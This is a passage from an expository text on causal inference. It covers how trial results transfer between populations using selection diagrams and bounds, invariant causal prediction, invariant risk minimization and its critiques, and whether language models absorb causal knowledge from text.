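In Los Angeles, 80% of people are young, so the average effect there is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points. In New York, only 40% are young.

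**Age.** Assume that the cities differ only in the ages of their residents, so that the single selection node points to age. Writing z for age and P* for probabilities in New York, the transport formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from New York's census. The calculation is

With the drug: 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.52

Without the drug: 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.34

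The drug's average effect in New York is therefore 18 points, not 26. Demographers have reweighted figures like this for about a century. The theory adds the condition that the variables in z must block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome once the analyst has deleted the arrows into treatment. Age meets this condition here because New York's age distribution affects the outcome only through each person's age.

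**A proxy for age.** Now suppose nobody recorded age, and the trial recorded language test scores instead. The table is the same, but its rows are labeled "high score" and "low score". Again, 80% of people in Los Angeles are in the top row, compared with 40% in New York. Language skill doesn't affect whether people take the drug or recover, and is related to both only because it depends on age.

Assume that 80% of people are young in both cities. In Los Angeles all the young people score high and all the old people score low, but in New York half of the young people score low too. The selection node points to the score, and the correct formula is

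P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

The effect in New York is 26 points, just as in Los Angeles. Reweighting by score would give 18, which is wrong because low scorers in the two cities differ in age. Low scorers in Los Angeles are all old, and the drug helps them by 10 points. In New York two thirds of low scorers are young, so the drug helps them by 23 points on average.

If the drug's side effects make it worth using only when the benefit is at least 20 points, New York should adopt it in the proxy case and reject it in the age case. Yet the trial table and the New York percentages are the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any records of x, y and z that fit the proxy graph also fit the age graph, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which formula to use and has to know what z is and why it differs.

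**A variable between treatment and outcome.** In the last example, z is something the drug changes, such as whether a patient's blood pressure falls, and this in turn affects recovery. The selection node points to z because people in the two cities respond differently. The formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)

Suppose blood pressure fell in 75% of the people given the drug in Los Angeles. Of these, 80% recovered, compared with 40% of the others given the drug, or 70% overall. In New York, blood pressure falls in only 25% of the people who take the drug. If everyone there took it, 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 50% would recover. It would be a mistake to weight by P*(z) here, as we did for age, because that figure includes New Yorkers who don't take the drug.

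This formula still holds if a hidden factor affects both treatment and recovery, but not if one affects both treatment and blood pressure, or both blood pressure and recovery. If New Yorkers who take the drug also tend to eat better, their blood pressure might have fallen without it. One remedy is to run a second trial in New York that measures only blood pressure, which may be much easier than following patients until they recover.

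### What the general algorithm decides

Real diagrams can have many variables and several selection nodes. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that takes any selection diagram and either returns a transport formula or reports failure. It splits the effect into factors and checks whether each one has a source. Some factors carry over unchanged from the experiments, and others can be computed from the new population's own records. If a factor has neither source, the algorithm stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible.

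Like the do-calculus, the algorithm is complete, so it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, there are two models that fit the diagram, all the experiments in the old population and all the records from both populations, but give different effects in the new one. An additional assumption, such as that the treatment and age don't interact, might still determine the effect. Even though the algorithm is complete, its answer can be wrong if the diagram is wrong.

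The coin models from the previous section illustrate a case where no formula can carry the finding to a new population. Suppose a trial has confirmed that Los Angeles is like model B, where the drug causes every recovery. New York's records fit both that model and model A, where a hidden trait causes the recoveries and the drug does nothing. The selection node points to recovery, meaning that recovery may work differently in New York, so the Los Angeles trial cannot show which model is right there. Bareinboim and Pearl use a similar pair of models to prove that carrying the finding over is impossible in this case.

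Transfer can fail even when the node doesn't point to the outcome. In the blood-pressure example, a hidden common cause of treatment and blood pressure is enough to rule out any transfer formula.

Several studies together can sometimes determine an effect that none of them determines alone. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) contrasts this with ordinary meta-analysis, which takes weighted averages of studies from different populations, "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Selection diagrams instead show which part of each study applies to the population of interest.

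### Where the diagram comes from

Pearl and Bareinboim concede that drawing the diagram takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one population, since the analyst must also know which mechanisms differ between the populations. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the standard theory also requires both populations to have the same variables and the same graph. It therefore does not cover two hospitals that record different variables.

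The age formula also needs trial results for every kind of person in the new population. Trials often have strict entry rules, so this condition fails regularly. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) handles this by changing the target population on some traits, which gives a usable estimate for a slightly different population.

Mehrotra and colleagues found in simulations that analysts do better to start with the causes of the outcome than with the visible differences between the two populations. The true effect was 70 in the study population and 40 in the target. Every set of variables that included the one responsible for this difference gave unbiased estimates. Adding other causes of the outcome made the estimates more precise, while adding variables that merely differed between the populations made them less precise.

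### Stable outcomes or stable effects

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, argue that selection diagrams often require too much. For the age formula to hold, people of the same age must be as likely to recover in one city as in the other, both with the drug and without it. The analyst must therefore account for every cause of recovery that differs between the cities. Epidemiologists have traditionally made the weaker assumption that the *size* of the effect is the same among similar people.

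Their best example is a trial that finds no effect of homeopathy on heart disease. Suppose another country has more heart disease for reasons nobody has measured. A selection node then points to the outcome, and under the theory we can't conclude anything about homeopathy's effect in that country. Most people would still expect homeopathy to have no effect there.

The difficulty with the traditional approach is choosing how to measure the effect. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a stroke from 20% to 10% in one city, and the risk without the drug is 40% in another. If the ratio of risks is the same in both cities, the drug will cut the second city's risk to 20%. If the difference is the same, the drug will cut it only to 30%, so at most one of these assumptions can be right. Huitfeldt and colleagues favour the ratio of risks for treatments that prevent a bad outcome, and the ratio of the chances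 of avoiding the outcome for treatments that cause it. They derive this from a biological model of which patients respond, but the model requires that a preventive treatment never, or hardly ever, causes the outcome.

Mehrotra and colleagues give an invented example in which the risk of cognitive decline depends on blood pressure and a gene variant, but the risk difference due to treatment depends only on blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure alone therefore transfers the risk difference correctly but not the risk ratio. An analyst would need to know the form of the outcome equation to recognize this. The traditional approach thus needs fewer measurements but more knowledge of how the treatment works, which is reasonable for homeopathy but harder to defend for a new drug with a poorly understood mechanism. Both approaches remain in use, as in *Constructing external comparator groups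 via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (2026).

### Bounds when exact transfer fails

If no formula exists, the data may still limit the effect to a useful range. Suppose that in the age example 40% of New Yorkers are young, 50% are old and 10% are over 80, an age group that the trial excluded. The recovery rate among the over-80s could be anything from 0 to 100%, with or without the drug. Citywide recovery would then be between 48% and 58% with the drug and between 31% and 41% without it. The drug would therefore help on average, by between 7 and 27 percentage points.

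Partial transportability, the general version of this calculation, derives bounds that hold in every model of the new population that fits the diagram and the data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses such bounds to rule out some actions before any are tried in the new setting. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses them to find a predictor's worst possible error in a setting with no data. In one of that paper's constructed examples, a predictor that is wrong in at most 4% of cases in two training settings is wrong in about half of cases in a third setting.

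Another option is to relax the transport assumption by a stated amount, as *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) does. If New York's recovery rates at each age might differ from the trial's by up to 5 points, the estimate of 18 points becomes a range from 8 to 28. The drug could be useless or harmful on average only if the rates differed by 9 points or more. Someone who knows both cities can judge whether a difference that large is likely.

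### Patients and care in hospital records

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues proved in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (November 2026) that records from several hospitals cannot, in general, replace assumptions about which mechanisms differ. Hospital records reflect both patients' physiology and doctors' decisions. A lactate value, for example, exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Earlier research cited in the paper found that for most common laboratory tests, the order itself predicts three-year survival, whatever the result.

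It seems that comparing hospitals should separate the two, since biology is the same everywhere and practice is not. The paper's worked example shows why this fails. A model summarizes each patient's record as a flag for high risk of sepsis, and among flagged patients 67.6% die at hospital 1 and 77.3% at hospital 2. Two explanations fit the records exactly:

| | Different patients | Different care |
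|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, hospitals 1 and 2 | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Error rate of the flag | 10% | 0% |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| Deaths among other patients | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
| Effect of moving a sepsis patient from hospital 1 to 2 | none | 9.6 points more deaths |

If the patients differ, more of the flagged patients at hospital 1 are false alarms, which lowers the death rate among flagged patients there even though sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals. If the care differs, every flagged patient has sepsis, and patients with sepsis are more likely to die at hospital 2. About 340 flagged patients from each hospital are enough to detect the gap in death rates, but no number of such records can distinguish between these explanations. We therefore can't tell from the records whether the selection diagram should have a selection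 node pointing to the outcome.

Equal death rates would not be conclusive either, because differences in care could cancel out within each flagged or unflagged group, though Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation would be an unusual coincidence. A comparison between hospitals can therefore count against the combined claim that the biology is shared and the model's summary captures it equally well everywhere, but it cannot prove that the biology is shared.

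Better measurement can remove the ambiguity. One test is enough if every patient gets it and it captures all the physiology that matters for the outcome. If that physiology is a yes-or-no state like sepsis, two imperfect tests are also enough, provided their errors are independent and the hospitals have different proportions of sick patients. A separate study of the flag's accuracy would help too. If the flag were wrong for only 2% of patients at both hospitals, differences between patients could explain at most 2.9 of the 9.6 points. The proofs assume that ordering a test doesn't change the outcome, for example by triggering treatment. Where it does, the problem takes a different form.

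### Asking a model for advice somewhere else

Personalizing a model's advice can make it transfer better or worse to a new population. Suppose a clinic in New York uses a model trained in Los Angeles to decide who should get the drug in the two-city example. In the age case, a model that gives only the average effect of 26 points would mislead the clinic, while one that gives the effect at the patient's age would be right. In the proxy case, the average carries over perfectly, but a model that uses language scores would be wrong. It would estimate the benefit for low scorers at 10 points when it is 23, so a clinic that requires a benefit of 20 would wrongly withhold the drug from them.

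To rely on the model, the clinic would have to know:

- whether the model's figure is a causal effect even in Los Angeles;
- whether the treatment is the same in both places, which is doubtful for advice such as "exercise at least 15 minutes a day", an example Bareinboim and Pearl mention;
- which causes of recovery differ between the cities, including any that nobody recorded;
- whether each input is a cause of recovery or only a sign of one, and whether it arises in the same way in both places;
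- whether the training data included people like the clinic's patients;
- the local figures that the transport formula needs, such as the ages of its patients.

Good predictions on New York patients would not answer most of these questions. The clinic's doctors may be able to answer some, particularly those about who their patients are and why they order tests. For the rest, the clinic can work out how much the missing answer could change the effect. If the whole range were above 20 points, the clinic could go ahead without the answer. With the range of 7 to 27 points from the trial that excluded people over 80, it would need to learn more about those patients first.

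## The view that stability across settings reveals causes

Differences between hospitals or cities make it harder to apply a finding from one to another, but they can also help show which relations are causal. If hospitals treat similar patients differently, their combined records resemble the results of an unplanned experiment. A relation that holds in all the hospitals is more likely to be causal, because correlations without a causal basis often fail to hold when conditions change.

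The coin models, which fit one hospital's records equally well, illustrate this. Suppose a second hospital gives out the drug by a rule unrelated to the hidden trait. If the drug causes recovery (model B), all the patients who take it there will still recover. If the hidden trait causes recovery (model A), only half of them will. The change of rule lets the analyst distinguish the models, as a trial would, even if the analyst knows only that the records come from two places.

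### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). The user supplies records from at least two environments, an outcome and a list of variables that might cause it. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every possible set of the candidate variables, including the empty set.
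2. For each set, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. A simple version fits one linear regression to all the records and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
3. Reject the sets that fail the test at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

For example, suppose the outcome is patients' pain after surgery. The candidate causes are the dose of a painkiller, which affects pain; the patient's age, which affects only the dose; and the number of follow-up visits, which depends on the pain. Two hospitals give different doses and have different rules for booking visits.

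| Set | Relation to pain in the two hospitals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Average pain differs because doses differ | Rejected |
| Age | Patients of the same age get different doses | Rejected |
| Any set with visits | The same number of visits goes with different amounts of pain | Rejected |
| Dose | Same | Accepted |
| Dose and age | Same | Accepted |

Dose is the only variable in both accepted sets, so ICP reports it as a cause. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proved more generally that if the environments differ in enough ways, the stable sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its direct or indirect effects. A stable set can therefore include variables that aren't direct causes, such as age, but keeping only the variables shared by all the stable sets removes them.

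### The guarantee and its conditions

Peters and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable ICP reports is a direct cause of the outcome. The full set of direct causes is one of the sets ICP tests, and because its relation to the outcome is stable, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test doesn't reject it, the overlap of the accepted sets, which ICP reports, contains only direct causes. The guarantee holds however many other sets ICP tests and whatever mistakes the test makes about them. For linear models, ICP also gives a confidence interval for the size of each variable's effect.

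The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The environments do not change how the outcome arises from its direct causes, including the distribution of the chance influences on it.
- No hidden factor affects both the outcome and its direct causes.
- The division of the records into environments does not depend on the outcome or its effects.
- The test's statistical assumptions, such as linearity, are correct.

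In a selection diagram, the condition about how the outcome arises means that no selection node points to the outcome. Hospital records generally can't confirm this, as the sepsis example showed. ICP therefore still needs a causal assumption, but a smaller one than a full causal graph, because it concerns only the mechanism that produces the outcome. This assumption may be easy to defend in a laboratory, because biologists know which gene they deleted.

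When the environments contain too little information, ICP usually identifies no causes. If there is only one environment, the empty set passes automatically, so the overlap is empty. The empty set can also pass because effects cancel out. In one example from Peters and colleagues, two variables affect the outcome, but its distribution is the same in all three environments. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they proved that enough data would reveal every direct cause if each variable other than the outcome were shifted separately in some environment. Few collections of hospital records come close to meeting this condition, so an empty result is not evidence that a variable has no effect.

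If the conditions are false, ICP can also report something as a cause when it isn't. Suppose model A is true, and the only difference at the second hospital is that 60% of patients have the hidden trait instead of 50%. Everyone who takes the drug still recovers and nobody else does, so the set containing the drug passes. The overall recovery rate has changed, so the empty set fails. ICP then reports a useless drug as a cause of recovery, and more records would only strengthen the result.

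Something similar could have happened in an analysis of 4,739 American school pupils by Peters and colleagues. They split the pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and looked for causes of getting a degree. Of 8,192 sets of variables, 1,565 passed the stability test. They found that a high test score made a degree more likely and that having a father without a degree made it less likely, and they call the effect of the test score plausible. But if ambitious families tend to live near colleges, and ambition improves both test scores and the chance of a degree, the score might have been selected only because it reflects ambition.

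### Checking the answers by experiment

Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to yeast, where they could check its results against experiments. The data gave the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the normal samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They held back a third of the deletions at a time, ran ICP on the rest, and checked whether deleting a supposed cause had changed the activity of its target.

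Eight of the reported pairs could be checked in this way, and six were correct, while random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. Of the eight strongest pairs from each of four other methods, only one or two were correct. This is good evidence that stability carries causal information. However, two of the eight pairs failed the check, even though the researchers had set the significance level so that the chance of even one false cause would be at most 1% if all the conditions held. They thought some conditions were probably false, though noise in the experiments could also explain the failures. When they accepted models that fitted less well, only 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

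The test for stability can also be unreliable. In Patel's simulations, two natural choices of test rejected the true set of causes in 49% and 100% of cases with a linear outcome, instead of the intended 5%. The best design had error rates of 6% to 9%. Once the test rejects the true set, the overlap can contain a false cause. Patel points out that large differences between environments make stability more informative but harder to test, because they leave fewer comparable cases.

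### Learning stable features

ICP needs a list of meaningful variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of sets to test, so it is impractical for images, whose inputs are thousands of pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to train a network to find stable features itself. Suppose most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. Ordinary training (ERM) will produce a network that relies on the background and fails on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass, and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is unstable, and a learner could use that difference to discard the link. Developers normally lose this information by pooling and shuffling the data.

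The paper's main example has three equations:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from the other two, using data from one environment where σ² is 10 and another where it is 20. The best linear predictions have these coefficients:

| Inputs | Coefficient | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
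| X₁ alone | on X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | on X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | on X₁ | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Both | on X₂ | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The coefficient on X₂ alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), which changes with the environment. Only the regression on X₁ alone is stable, and its coefficient is the true effect of X₁ on Y.

ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the rule 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂. Its average squared error is about 0.94, compared with 15 for the stable rule, so it would also predict much better on held-out data from the same environments. But if someone set X₂ to a million, Y would not change, while the rule's prediction would rise to about 940,000.

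ICP doesn't suit this example because its conditions require the noise in Y to be the same in every environment, and here it differs. With unlimited data, ICP would reject every set and report nothing. With a thousand records from each environment, the simple test described above would probably reject X₁, whose errors have twice the variance in one environment as in the other, and accept X₂, whose error variances are about 0.96 and 0.98. ICP would then wrongly report X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause of Y.

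### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from the features. Writing Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment e

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a model that predicts well under the constraint that it uses only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A predictor that meets this constraint is called invariant. Under the usual measures of error, the average outcome for given values of these features is then the same in every environment. Unlike invariant causal prediction (ICP), IRM allows the noise around that average to vary between environments.

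This problem is very hard to solve directly, because checking any candidate Φ means finding the best classifier for it in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. If multiplying every prediction by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there isn't zero, which adds a penalty. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

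In the example, the best rule that uses only X₂ is 0.97 X₂ when fitted to the pooled data. Multiplying its predictions by 0.984 would reduce the error in the first environment, and multiplying them by 1.008 would reduce it in the second, so the rule has a penalty in both. Among all linear rules in X₁ and X₂, only two have no penalty in either environment. One always predicts zero, and the other is X₁, which has the smaller error. With a large enough λ, IRMv1 therefore finds the causal rule.

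### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on neural networks with Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digit images. The network has to tell whether a digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape can be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

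| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label reversed. IRMv1 did almost as well as a network trained without colour, although nothing in its training marked colour as unreliable.

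The 66.9% figure somewhat overstates how well IRMv1 would do in practice. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that the researchers chose the network's settings partly by its accuracy on data from the test environment, which a real user would not have. When Kamath and colleagues tried random settings, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on this task. But the network that looked best on the training environments alone had a higher test error than a rule that always predicts zero.

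### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in linear problems, a predictor that is invariant across enough training environments is invariant across all environments, provided the training environments differ sufficiently. Their theorem requires more environments as the number of inputs grows, though they observed that two were often enough in practice. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

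*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. If the mixing is linear, invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs more training environments than there are environmental features. With too few environments, some combination of the environmental features will look stable by coincidence.

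Suppose two environmental features, background and lighting, have equal noise. Their links to the label have strengths 1 and 3 in one country, and 3 and 1 in another. Neither link is stable, but the sum of the features has a strength of 4 in both countries, so a predictor that uses the sum satisfies IRM's invariance condition. In a third country, where both strengths are 1, the sum has a strength of only 2 and the predictor is miscalibrated. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the best solution to the IRM objective in such cases always uses environmental features, because this gives a lower training error than the correct invariant predictor. Photographs differ in many more than two such ways, and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments.

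For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs like the training data and all the features on other inputs. Its IRM penalty is almost zero, and it matches the correct predictor on nearly all the training data. However, it behaves like ERM in a test environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, which is the situation IRM was meant for. If the environmental correlations are strongly reversed there, it is wrong almost every time. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it.

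### How the penalty can miss the stable rule

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which remains even with unlimited data and any number of environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, each +1 or −1. X₁ stands for the digit's shape and differs from the label Y 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ stands for colour and differs from Y 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The full IRM objective gives the right answer, 0.8 X₁. IRMv1 with a very heavy penalty gives a rule that depends on colour even more than ERM's. The table shows each rule's prediction when X₁ is +1, and its error when colour differs from the label 90% of the time.

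| Method | Prediction if X₂ = +1 | Prediction if X₂ = −1 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1, very heavy penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The IRMv1 rule incurs no penalty because its mistakes cancel. When shape and colour agree, its prediction of 0.96 is above the true averages in the two training environments, 0.95 and 0.93. When they disagree, its prediction of 0.29 is below the true averages, 0.38 and 0.50. Multiplying all the predictions by one number can't correct both mistakes, so the slope is zero in both environments. The rule would fail the full objective because a more flexible classifier could improve on it. Adding more training environments doesn't help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them.

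In experiments with real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. The theory predicts that it does worse, but even this milder result removes the advantage that the original experiment seemed to show.

### Replies and repairs

Kamath and colleagues defend IRM against part of Rosenfeld's criticism by pointing out that the nonlinear counterexample relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can effectively memorize which inputs come from those environments. They also cite work by Ahuja and colleagues arguing that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. This reply narrows the objection but doesn't remove it, because a user who wants a model to work somewhere very different has no guarantee of such overlap.

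They also proved that if the inputs and labels have finitely many possible values and the environments vary smoothly enough, almost any two training environments are enough to find every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. But this result applies to the full IRM objective, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. Even with the full objective, there may be several invariant predictors, and the one with the lowest training error may not be the best in other environments.

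Other researchers have tried to fix the practical method. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) confirms that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and extends the IRMv1 penalty to artificially varied environments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a version by Ahuja and colleagues (2021) that also limits how much information the features carry, which helps when the stable features fully determine the label. ZIN, a 2022 method described in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), uses auxiliary information to divide the data into environments when nobody has labelled them.

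All of these methods need the misleading correlations to vary across training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls this condition crucial in applying IRM to text. If colour had matched the label in 85% of images in both training environments, it would have been perfectly stable, and a better penalty would not have helped. It is also doubtful whether these methods predict better than ERM on real datasets.

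### Stable causes and stable symptoms

ICP can support a claim such as "the dose affects pain, with 95% confidence", if the user can defend the method's conditions. The confidence level covers only errors due to chance, so the user has to judge from knowledge of the hospitals whether they differ in some hidden cause of pain.

An invariant risk minimization (IRM) predictor does not support a causal claim, even when it works as intended. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses just the direct causes of the outcome. But invariance across a few training environments is a much weaker condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the invariant features in their model could equally well be causes or effects of the label. The same is true of Colored MNIST, where sampling the image first and then the label gives the same data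 distribution as sampling the label first. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) classifies IRM as a method for robust prediction, not for identifying causal effects.

Suppose that 20% of patients at every hospital have an infection, and that 90% of infected patients have a fever, compared with 10% of the others. Then at every hospital, 69% of patients with a fever are infected. Fever is a stable feature, and an IRM model would be right to use it for diagnosis. But lowering a patient's temperature would not cure the infection. Given the same records, ICP would most likely report no causes, because the infection rate is the same at every hospital, so the empty set passes. Testing for stability would give evidence against fever as a cause only if the records included a hospital where something else, such as routine use of paracetamol,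 had changed patients' temperatures.

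## The view that models absorb causal knowledge from text and tasks

The hospital records at the end of the last section could not show whether fever is a cause or an effect of infection, but a medical textbook can, because it draws on experiments and knowledge of how the body works. Large language models train on such books, along with trial reports, repair manuals and advice columns. According to this view, they can therefore learn causal facts without running an experiment or starting from a causal graph.

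A second argument for this view is that if a system keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in many different ways, it must have learned how that environment works, however its developers trained it.

### Trial reports as training data

Text can supply causal information that patient records lack. No number of records can distinguish the two coin models, but suppose the training data also include reports of small trials. Each report says that researchers gave the drug to ten patients chosen at random, and ends with the number who recovered. That number is always ten if the drug causes recovery (model B) and varies around five if a hidden trait does (model A). A network trained only to predict the next word will learn different endings in the two cases, and its prediction amounts to an estimate of P(recovery | do(drug)).

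This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which compares models over a fixed list of variables. Here the list is longer, because it includes what experimenters did and wrote down. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a possible "loop hole" in the theorem and defines it formally. A structural causal model M₂ is a *meta SCM* with respect to another model, M₁, if someone who only observes M₂ can answer questions about interventions in M₁.

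Their example starts from a real correlation between how much chocolate a country's people eat and its number of Nobel laureates per head (r = 0.79), which presumably exists because wealth increases both. In a simplified M₁, three fair coins stand for wealth and two other influences, A and B. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and A coins both land heads, and it has many laureates if the wealth and B coins both land heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate. Making a country eat a lot of chocolate would not affect its number of laureates, so P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) is still a quarter.

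M₂ has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of M₁. The graph has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, but none between chocolate and laureates. Someone who observes this graph, perhaps by reading an encyclopedia, and knows the overall share of countries with many laureates will correctly answer a quarter instead of a half.

A learner can get the same causal fact from measurements or from text that states it. Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with the effect of altitude on temperature. A researcher can measure both in many places and infer the direction of the effect, given assumptions about the form of the equations. A language model can learn the conclusion from Wikipedia, which makes up over 6 GiB of one widely used training set. However, a model that learns from text will also learn false causal claims, because some texts are wrong.

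### The "causal parrot" objection

Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models are "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge from their training data without understanding it. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the answer was in its training data and repeating it minimized the training error. They have not proved this. A proof would require identifying the processes that put causal facts into the training text and showing that the correct answers had the lowest training error, which they consider infeasible or at least "fiendishly difficult". Their experiments, which had mixed results, tested only whether several models answered correctly, so they cannot show why a model got an answer right.

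People who trust language models on causal questions can accept much of this account. Zečević and colleagues call a model causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. A doctor who has read that streptomycin helps against tuberculosis is also repeating a claim, which rests on evidence such as the 1948 trial. A language model's claim can rest on the same evidence if the model reports it correctly. Recitation is therefore a good enough basis for an answer when somebody has already done the experiment. The objection is much stronger when nobody has, because a model that only recites would have nothing to repeat.

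A claim can be wrong even when a model reproduces it accurately. A model trained only on the totals from the 1986 kidney-stone study could easily output the claim that keyhole surgery works better. Selective publication can also mislead. Suppose a drug is useless and half of patients recover anyway. If a thousand research groups each give it to ten patients, about eleven groups will see nine or more recoveries by chance. If only those groups publish, every report in the training data will make the drug look highly effective.

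Inferring what is true from what people report requires an assumption about how they decide what to write. A user can avoid relying on the model for this inference by asking which study supports the claim and reading it. The user still has to judge whether the finding applies to the case at hand, as with any trial from another population.

### Learning passively from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish learning passively from learning from observational data, two ideas that critics of language models often confuse. A passive learner can have interventional data, because the results of an experiment are still interventional for someone who only reads about them.

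The researchers asked whether a passive learner could learn how to experiment, as well as the results of particular experiments. They built artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. An agent first had five moves, enough to set each variable once and see how the others changed. It then had to make a specified variable as large as possible.

An expert program played this game optimally by setting each variable in turn, working out the graph and using it to choose the best action. The learning agent only learned to predict the expert's moves, much as a language model learns to predict a writer's words, and never acted during training.

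In every training world, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although a common cause could make them correlate. In the test worlds, D was on the strongest causal path to E, and the agent had to maximize E. Each variable had its own inputs and outputs, so the network's design did not automatically extend what it learned about A and B to D and E.

The agent still carried out its experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Lampinen's team also compared its choices with four simpler strategies. One repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the target, one used the experiment that had changed the target most, and two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's strategy better than any of these. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered. The agent experimented on just those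 five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In the test game, objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the player earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in the one property that matters. The player is not told which property this is, but can first alter objects and see which choices earn a reward. The prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

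Explanations can also resolve ambiguities in the data. In another experiment, agents trained on games where the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't reveal which property mattered. The agents also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned one property, such as shape or texture. Later, when no object was unique in all three, they chose by the property their explanations had mentioned. The explanations served as the causal assumption, and the agents could not have used the rewards to detect a wrong explanation.

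These experiments are good evidence that a passively trained system can learn how to find out about causes. They are much weaker evidence that its answers about a particular drug are correct when it can't experiment. Follow-up tests showed that the agents had to intervene in the new world rather than just watch it. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that their worlds were small and simple, and that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning.

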